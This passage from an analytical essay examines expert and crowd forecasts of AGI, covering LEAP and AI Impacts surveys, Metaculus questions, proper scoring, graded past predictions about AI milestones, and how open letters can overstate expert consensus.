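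Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between their four groups of experts, whereas in the interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers expected faster progress than academics. Of Murphy and colleagues' 408 comparisons between groups, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the industry average could easily hide a gap between those companies and everyone else. The groups were also too small to reveal modest differences reliably.

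### The AGI forecasts of 2026

LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. FRI defined it as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by performance in 2025) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

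Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, they then forecast the year. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 date applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. To find the overall chance by a given year, we have to multiply by the 80%. Here is the result for someone who holds all of the expert medians:

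| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This person gives AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Her overall chance reaches 50% when her conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 or 2058 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. A superforecaster whose two forecasts matched that group's medians would likewise give only a 40% chance by 2047.

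There may be no expert who gave the median answer to both questions. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 60%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 50%, 20% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the LEAP results, but the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 16% and about 86%, with a median of 30%. FRI could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

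LEAP's forecast of even odds of AGI by the late 2050s is surprisingly late compared with the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, which gave 2042 for HLMI. HLMI covers physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so in those respects it is harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI. LEAP's panelists had also seen more than a year of further progress. But the AI Impacts question assumes no major disruption to science, and LEAP's requires a majority of the panel to be convinced. The two projects also question different people and combine their answers differently, so the 15-year gap can't be attributed to any one cause.

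FRI's account of the survey also has a footnote that describes AGI as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best humans is much harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, and is closer to superintelligence. Someone who read only the footnote could think the panel had forecast this harder achievement.

Panelists in the same survey also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey began. Asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected it to be positive. Superforecasters had expected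 slightly less progress than experts in 2025, but they now gave an earlier median year for AGI and were more hopeful about the effects of AI.

The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered risks and gave no new date for AGI. Many of its questions asked forecasters to assume either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and a 5% chance if it is rapid, with a catastrophe defined as one that kills more than 10% of people within five years. These figures show how much more dangerous the median expert thinks rapid progress would be, but an overall risk also depends on how likely rapid progress is, which they don't include. Someone who thought slow progress had an 80% chance and rapid progress 20% would get an overall risk of 1.8%. At 40% and 60%, the risk would be 3.4%.

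### Questions that the panel itself will settle

AGI is hard to define in a way that everyone will accept when the time comes. FRI deals with this by asking what LEAP panelists will later say. The question can then be resolved even if nobody can write a good test for AGI in advance, and an expert with an unusual idea of AGI can still sensibly forecast what her colleagues will think. But her forecast combines her beliefs about AI with her beliefs about the panel.

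This caused a dispute in 2025. LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The question was what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for the actual level of progress. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. FRI reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

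Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of panelists is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The difference can be large. If q is an expert's probability of rapid progress, a is the share of panelists she expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b is the share she expects to choose it anyway if it doesn't, then the average share she should expect is

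q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 95% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Her answer should be 9.5% + 13.5%, or 23%. Another expert might give rapid progress a 40% chance, but expect only 50% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. His answer should be 20% + 3%, also 23%. We therefore can't work out either expert's probability from the answer alone.

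We also don't know how many panelists understood LEAP's question. One panelist admitted in the comments under Bouchard's post that he had read the percentage as the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. The blogger titotal argued in a follow-up post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that respondents were likely to make this mistake because the question was long and complex.

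A LEAP report author replied that asking about the panel's later choice made it possible to reward accuracy, and at first defended presenting the shares as probabilities. By 2 December 2025, FRI had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show how respondents understood the question when they answered. The question was one of 18 in the report, and the mistake doesn't affect forecasts of things like electricity use.

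Bouchard also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In it, AI can handle about half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. The question offered no option for stagnation. The LEAP author answered that panelists had to choose only the best match, so anything slower than the scenario would still count as slow, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. That is a fair defence of the question's logic, but labelling a scenario with such capable AI "slow" could still have influenced the answers. Measuring that effect would require a second version of the question with a slower option.

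The 2026 AGI question avoids the main error because it asks for the probability that most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Even so, an expert who is confident that AGI will exist by 2045 could give a later year if she expects her colleagues to take five years to admit it. The question also extends to 2100, when the average respondent to LEAP's first survey, who was 37, would be 112, so today's panelists won't be the ones judging the outcome then.

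LEAP's short summaries can also give a different impression from its full reports. In its fifth survey, LEAP asked superforecasters when AI would match them at forecasting. Good Judgment, the company that recruited most of LEAP's superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that FRI's blog post made the forecasters sound more bullish than the full report did.

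### Metaculus and self-selected forecasters

Most Metaculus forecasters sign up on their own rather than being selected. They join because they are interested in forecasting or in the subject of a question, and they choose which questions to answer. Metaculus runs a tournament on AI and jobs with the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy. The participants include professional forecasters and members of the public interested in AI, employment or forecasting, and all of them have to explain their reasoning (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2026). Early results had US employment falling by 3.4% by 2035 because of AI, while government projections had it growing by 3.1% over the decade. Some of that difference may come from who took part, if people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to enter.

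Metaculus has two well-known questions about when general AI will arrive, and both resolve by tests rather than by anyone's later opinion. The easier one requires a single system to pass a Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a human), solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the SAT's mathematics section, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. The harder one requires a system to pass a longer, adversarial Turing test, do well on exam questions in dozens of subjects and on programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

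Each question concerns a different event from LEAP's. A system could pass all four of the easier question's tests and still be unable to do most office jobs, while one that outperforms most professionals at every desk job could fail the harder question because it can't put together a model car. Bouchard cites a separate Metaculus forecast of mid-2032 for a reliable household robot, so the robotics requirement could plausibly delay the harder question's date. A journalist who quotes a Metaculus date for "AGI" next to LEAP's 2050 is comparing forecasts of different events, even before allowing for LEAP's 80%.

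Fixed tests make results harder to dispute, but people can then forecast whether the test will be met instead of what it was meant to measure. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes Metaculus and prediction markets for tricky resolution criteria and for covering so few questions.

Newcomers can move Metaculus's headline date even if nobody changes their mind, as they can in the AI Impacts surveys. To know whether forecasters have changed their minds, we would have to follow the same people over time, as LEAP does with the panelists who answer repeated questions.

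Some forecasters are now AI systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. These systems may be accurate, but because they rely on language models from a handful of companies, a hundred of their forecasts are likely to share many errors.

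### What scoring can and cannot do

AI Impacts pays its respondents the same amount regardless of how accurate their forecasts are. Murphy and colleagues tied LEAP's rewards to proper scoring rules, under which people do best on average by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

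Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. It rises to 0.30 if she exaggerates and says 100%, and to 0.25 if she hedges and says 50%. Her expected penalty is lowest when she reports what she believes, and over many questions the scores show whose forecasts are best.

Crowds of forecasters do well on questions that have already resolved. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though there was systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen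 from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, though 300 days is a small fraction of the time until 2050.

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI by 2050 until AGI arrives or 2050 passes. Until then, forecasters face no penalty for a careless answer, and a prize paid decades later is a weak incentive. It is even weaker for someone who expects AI to have killed everyone or made money worthless by then.

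LEAP includes questions that resolve as early as the end of 2025, partly so that FRI can see whether people who forecast the near future well have different views about the distant future. This is reasonable if both kinds of forecast depend on the same understanding of AI. But two experts can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether progress will stall in the 2030s, and then we can't use their early accuracy to decide which of them to believe. Early results also don't necessarily favour one kind of forecaster. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall.

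When experts disagree about the near future, one resolved question may be only weak evidence of who has the better model. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 40%. The first therefore gives a 90% chance that it won't arrive by then, and the second 60%. If it doesn't, the odds that the first expert has the better model rise by a factor of only 1.5, and the second expert's forecast could still have been reasonable. If AGI does arrive by 2030, the odds shift towards the second expert by a factor of four.

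Organizers can also pay forecasters now for predicting what other forecasters say. This gives them a reason to take a distant question seriously, and it works well if the other forecasters are well informed and honest. But a panelist who has good evidence that everyone else is wrong will earn less by reporting it than by predicting the usual answer. The payments could therefore make the experts' forecasts less independent, which would make a large majority among them less informative.

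## How past expert forecasts about AI turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI by 2050, but the dates for many other AI forecasts have passed. Some are old predictions that human-level AI would exist by now. Most are about smaller things, such as test scores and company revenue, and they give some idea of how well the people who forecast superintelligence understand AI progress.

### Predictions collected since 1950

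In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a computer would pass the test now named after him about 30% of the time. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future AI, later searched the literature for predictions about AI and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI*. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the year they gave a 50% chance if they gave probabilities. If someone gave a date only for superintelligence or some partial form of AI, he used that date unchanged.

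The predicted dates varied widely, often differing by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and their timescales were similar to those of the rest. A prediction of "20 years" made in 1970 and the same prediction made in 1990 can't both be right, so this clustering suggests that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date.

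A forecaster can have good reason to keep saying that AI is 20 years away. If AI needs one missing idea, and researchers have a 3.4% chance of finding it each year, then until they find it, they always have about an even chance of doing so within the next 20 years. But anyone who claims to see steady progress towards AI should expect the wait to shrink. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waits.

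Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular claim, the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is not much more than the nine or so expected if the predictions were spread evenly across the thirty years on either side of that point. According to the reading group's notes, the correlation between a predictor's age and the predicted wait is close to zero.

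The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column on how each person reached a date, and treated everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. That label can include non-experts who rely on experts, and it leaves out experts who give reasons for their dates. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist, and Rodney Brooks, the roboticist, were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Sotala (2016) acknowledged the error in a post of the same title, and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

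Armstrong then recounted the predictions by what people actually did, using a version of the data that Grace had edited:

| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. The recount removes a reason for thinking that AI researchers know no more than anyone else, but it can't show that they predict well, since nobody knows the right date. It also suggests that the habit of predicting AI a favourite number of years away is mostly found among AGI researchers and futurists.

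Collected public statements tend to give earlier dates for AI than surveys do, because people who expect little to happen soon rarely write books about it. In the reading group's notes on similar groups of people, survey dates were up to 23 years later than dates from statements. The notes also list some old surveys. In 1972, researchers split fairly evenly between expecting human-level AI in 20 years, in 50 years and later than that. In an informal poll at a 2006 conference, 82% said that it was more than 50 years away or would never come. Researchers have not always said that AI is near, so it is somewhat more informative when many of them say so now.

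### AI Impacts' milestones

In each survey round, AI Impacts also asks when AI will reach particular milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 answers in 2023, when the survey's 32 milestones were seven years old. These are some of them, with the median years that respondents gave for even odds:

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached, by Alexander's grading |
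|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
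| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | not by 2023 |

Alexander found no consistent bias in the 2016 forecasts. He counted six milestones that AI reached earlier than predicted and six that it reached later or had missed. Read strictly, his table shows eight that were late or missed, though AI reached three of those within about a year of the predicted date. Respondents had also given a year by which they were 90% sure AI would reach each milestone, and only Angry Birds had missed that date.

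The 2022 forecasts, mostly from different people, did much worse. By 2023, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than predicted. The median respondent expected AI to beat professional poker players at some future date, although it had already done so three years earlier. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five new milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks was also only weakly correlated with the actual order, at between 0.1 and 0.2.

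We shouldn't conclude much from the count of nine early and none late, because the earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, so a grader working in 2023 could find only early arrivals. A better test is how many milestones arrived before the year by which respondents gave them a 10% chance of arriving. If respondents judge their uncertainty well, only about one milestone in ten, or three of the 32, should ever arrive that early. Eight already had. AI had reached some of those eight before the survey, which may have confused respondents, but it had not yet reached the five credited to ChatGPT.

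Alexander suspects that the two panels reasoned in the same way and that the first was lucky. Respondents may pick a number of years that conveys how hard a task sounds, about three for easy, five to ten for medium and fifty for hard. If the task is then achieved in 2023, a forecast of "six years" looks prescient if it was made in 2016 but foolish if it was made in 2022. A panel that always gave the same number of years would have moved its dates six years later between 2016 and 2022, and a panel that learned nothing new would have kept the same dates. The median change was three years. This pattern resembles, on a smaller scale, the favourite forecasting distance in Armstrong and Sotala's collection.

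The later rounds are harder to grade. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2023 thought AI had at least an even chance of reaching each of two milestones by 2028: building a payment website from scratch, and writing a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's. It won't be possible to count fairly how many milestones came earlier or later than forecast until after 2028.

### The forecast for a great mathematics problem

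The largest apparent miss was in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median respondent in AI Impacts' December 2024 round expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and one had already been solved. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. If the proof is right, AI reached the milestone less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median forecast.

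When Todd wrote in late October, nobody had formally validated the proof, and he thought that doing so could take several years. OpenAI also claimed to have solved hundreds of lesser open problems by early October. Many of those results came with proofs that a computer can check line by line, and the company warned that the others might contain errors. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpoge announced in November is even newer. The evidence that AI has solved many open problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has solved one of the great ones. Solving the lesser problems would probably be enough to meet the milestone about theorems worthy of a top journal, which the 2022 respondents expected in 2037.

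LEAP's experts were less wrong, although they answered an easier question. They forecast when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help someone else solve one. Murphy and colleagues report a median chance of 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave at least even odds by 2030. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so the 2027 forecast could have been sensible, but a median date of 2054 is harder to excuse. Todd had given 7% by December 2027. He says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few people who did predict it, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

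Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis in 2012 to explain why AI is hard to forecast. They distinguished insight from grind, which is progress that follows from enough work and money. Managers can estimate how long a large project will take, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a great problem, because nobody knows how far away the missing idea is. If computers can now produce such ideas when given more computing power, mathematical insight has become more like grind, and possibly easier to forecast. Researchers won't know whether this is so until others have checked the computers' proofs.

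### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a cleaner comparison between experts and superforecasters, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 of them to forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and to try to change one another's minds. Of its 172 questions, 38 have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the groups gave these probabilities to what then happened in AI:

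| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. How much this should raise our trust in the experts depends on whether the questions are independent. If they are, the four ratios can be multiplied together, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But one cause, the rapid improvement of language models, probably accounts for all four results. If the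 questions amount to a single surprise, the odds are more like 3 to 1.

The climate questions suggest another reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. In both fields the experts expected more from technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

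Neither group's typical member did better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Even so, counting experts on superintelligence has no proven advantage over extending a trend.

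### LEAP's first results

LEAP started three years after the tournament, when ChatGPT was already well known, and its panelists still mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has published his own forecasts alongside the outcomes. Two of the questions were about FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming.

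| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd, well above the average of each group) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks with 80% success | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
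| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecast for task length went out of date before the survey closed. On 8 May 2026, three days before the close, METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the result more than doubled the earlier record of 1.5 hours and almost reached the medians for the end of the year. Todd had predicted six hours, and he thinks that forecast is on track.

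He gives two reasons for his errors in forecasting the test scores. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether that would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points instead of multiples. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years. A forecaster who notices only that it rose by two points in the first six months will expect 10%.

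A less distinguished group forecast one of the same tests more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, many recruited through social media and a newsletter, who made forecasts for the end of 2025 about a year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Most LEAP panelists, who answered later, expected a score below 32% even at the end of 2026. Epoch's group was also nearly right about a test of machine-learning research. Although half of them expected HLMI by 2030, they were not simply guessing high numbers. They forecast 62% on a cybersecurity test where the result was 82%, and 88% on a software test where the result was 80.9%.

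### Why two scorings disagree

Todd looks back over 18 months and concludes that nearly everyone expected AI to move too slowly. In his view superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, experts were somewhat better, and only company leaders were too optimistic, by a little. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to give the opposite lesson. By September 2026 its editors had settled five of the 11 predictions they follow, and four had missed:

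- In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outdo radiologists within five years.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one forecast that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The editors credit this forecast to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI.

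Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of forecasts. The Ledger records the loudest public predictions, which usually promise something dramatic by an early date, so the wrong ones tend to overestimate the pace of progress. It also includes a cautious prediction, Yann LeCun's that human-level AI is about a decade away, but nobody can check it for years. Marcus's remark about fantasy isn't on the list. A list of confident statements about what AI would not do soon could easily have found that four out of five underestimated the pace of progress.

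Todd mostly scores forecasts of measures that were already rising. Because he scores them before they are due, he can only identify forecasts that were too low. Revenue can pass a December forecast in July, but the forecast can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. He says his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. He also sits on the panel he is scoring and has a stake in the result. In a March 2025 article, he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He reports his own misses frankly, but that article looks better if most people underestimated the pace of progress.

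The two scorers also treat delay differently. Todd says that anyone who had expected company leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. If a leader promises something in six months and it takes 15, the prediction fits Todd's rule, but the Ledger records a miss. Both are right about what happened. Todd's method is more useful for estimating when superintelligence will arrive, since an error of nine months hardly matters over decades, while the Ledger's is more useful for deciding whether to believe a chief executive's deadline.

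The Ledger sometimes judged a different claim from the one the forecaster made. It quotes Hinton as saying that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but it tested whether AI had reduced the number of radiologists, and recorded a miss because that number had grown by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024. The growth shows that Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad, but not how well the software read scans in 2021. Altman had written only that the first agents might join the workforce in 2025, and Musk only that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. One failure doesn't refute a claim that something might happen or probably will, but it can fairly count against someone who makes many such claims.

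The successful prediction has the same problem. Yudkowsky made it in a public disagreement with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Neither said it would happen. The result favors Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's by a factor of about two, which is much weaker evidence than "hit" suggests. Reducing probabilities to hits and misses loses information in the same way as sorting forecasters into yes-sayers and no-sayers.

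### Tests, jobs and growth

The errors seem to follow a clearer pattern if we separate forecasts of AI's abilities from forecasts of its effects. Forecasts of test scores were mostly too cautious, with a few exceptions such as the software test in Epoch AI's report. This was true of superforecasters, experts, the public and Todd, in the 2022 tournament and again in LEAP.

Forecasts about jobs and growth had no such pattern. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and that there have been none. Anyone who took Hinton's prediction as a sign that hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists was badly wrong. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. LEAP panelists mostly expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by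 then, but the figure was 5.7%.

People underestimated AI company revenue as badly as they did the tests, even though revenue is an economic measure. The median forecast in Epoch AI's report was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be making $16 billion a year at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Even the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers thought wildly fast, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Yet Todd cites an estimate by the scenario's own team that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. People who underestimate revenue can therefore still overestimate how fast most other things will happen.

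Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI becomes impressive at the pace predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but useful only at the pace predicted by people who expect it later. The revenue figures count against his claim about usefulness, as Epoch AI notes, but the figures for jobs and growth support it.

Superintelligence is about what AI can do, so test scores are more direct evidence of it than employment is. But tests are tidier than real work. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark for automating AI research, whose tasks come with quick, clear feedback, unlike real research with millions of lines of code. An AI could pass every such test and still be unable to run a research programme. Forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests were wrong about one part of what superintelligence requires, and we don't know how large that part is.

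### Should long-range dates move?

People who expected too little of AI by 2026 may also expect too little of it by 2050. How far to move a long-range date depends on why the short-range forecast was wrong. Suppose that in 2022 an expert expected AI to pass some hard test in 2026 and AGI to arrive in 2042, and that AI passed the test in 2024. There are at least three explanations:

| What the early result means | New date for AGI |
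|---|---|
| AI is advancing twice as fast as she thought and will continue to | 2032 |
| AI gained two years and will now advance at the pace she expected | 2040 |
| The test was easier than it looked and says little about AGI | 2042 |

If she gives the first explanation a 25% probability, the second 50% and the third 25%, her average date moves 3.5 years earlier. She would have to be certain of the first explanation to justify moving the date ten years earlier.

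The argument for moving the date earlier is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, for identifiable reasons. They did so in 2022 and again in 2025, on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Todd's explanation is that people expected a faster trend to fade and confused multiples with points. Those mistakes would also affect forecasts about distant dates, and would produce larger errors over ten years than over one.

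Alexander argued against such adjustments in 2023. He had noticed that people cite whichever bias suits their view, with those who expect AI late saying that forecasters fall for hype and those who expect it early saying that forecasters are blind to change. He argued that the forecasters he knows have already considered both biases, so a reader who corrects for one of them is replacing hundreds of people's judgement with a quick guess. This argument is persuasive about suspected biases but less so about measured ones, because the people who answered in 2022 or 2024 could not have allowed for results that came later.

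A better argument comes from what happened when people did adjust their forecasts. Metaculus forecasters first gave 2055 as the date for the easier of the site's two AGI questions. After the language model GPT-3 was released in 2020, they moved the date about 20 years earlier, then gradually moved it 15 years later for no obvious reason. They moved it earlier again in April 2022, when Google published a larger model of a similar kind. At least one of those moves must have been a mistake. And anyone who had looked at AI Impacts' milestones in early 2022 would have seen AI still failing at StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry after the dates predicted for them. They would naturally have moved their own forecasts later, a few months before ChatGPT was released.

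Short-range results help even less in choosing which forecasters to believe. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. That finding was about risk rather than dates, but in Epoch AI's report, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected it later. The evidence that forecasters as a group underestimated progress on tests therefore doesn't show that those with the earliest AGI dates are right. Some people with late dates also expect high test scores but think the scores mean less.

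A reader should also adjust a forecast date only once for each surprise. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042 for HLMI in December 2024, before any of the results of 2025 and 2026, so moving that date a few years earlier is reasonable. LEAP's panelists gave 2050 for AGI in the spring of 2026, after seeing AI beat several of their own forecasts, and presumably took some account of that. The main results they could not have known about were that autumn's in mathematics, and how much those should count depends partly on whether the proofs hold.

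## Open letters, lists of names and other informal counts

Surveys and forecasting panels record how many people the organisers invited. But most people who follow the debate encounter expert opinion in looser forms, such as an open letter, a newspaper's list of worried pioneers, or their own memory of who has said what. These informal counts have no known pool of potential participants, and they leave out everyone who refused or kept quiet.

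### How 30% can look like 90%

Suppose a field has 20,000 researchers and 30% of them think superintelligence is near. Of these 6,000, 20% say so publicly, by signing letters or talking to reporters. Of the 14,000 who disagree, only 1% speak publicly. A reader who counts public statements will find 1,200 researchers who think superintelligence is near and 140 who don't, so the share who think it is near will look like about 90% instead of 30%.

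The tally depends on how often each side speaks as well as on how large it is:

public ratio of yes to no = true ratio × (share of yes-sayers who speak / share of no-sayers who speak)

Here that is 6,000/14,000 × 20%/1%, or about 8.6. The reader sees the 8.6 but not the two shares, so the same tally could come from very different fields:

| How many times as likely yes-sayers are to speak | True share of yes-sayers behind a tally of 1,200 to 140 |
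|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 20 | 30% |
| 50 | 15% |

A longer list doesn't fix this. If everyone became twice as willing to speak, the tally would be 2,400 to 280, which is just as misleading.

People who think superintelligence is near and dangerous have a more urgent reason to speak up than people who think it is far off, who are also seldom asked to sign letters saying so. Money and reputation also affect who speaks, and the bias can run the other way. In a university department where the subject makes people look like crackpots, those who think superintelligence is near may keep quiet.

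### What four statements asked people to endorse

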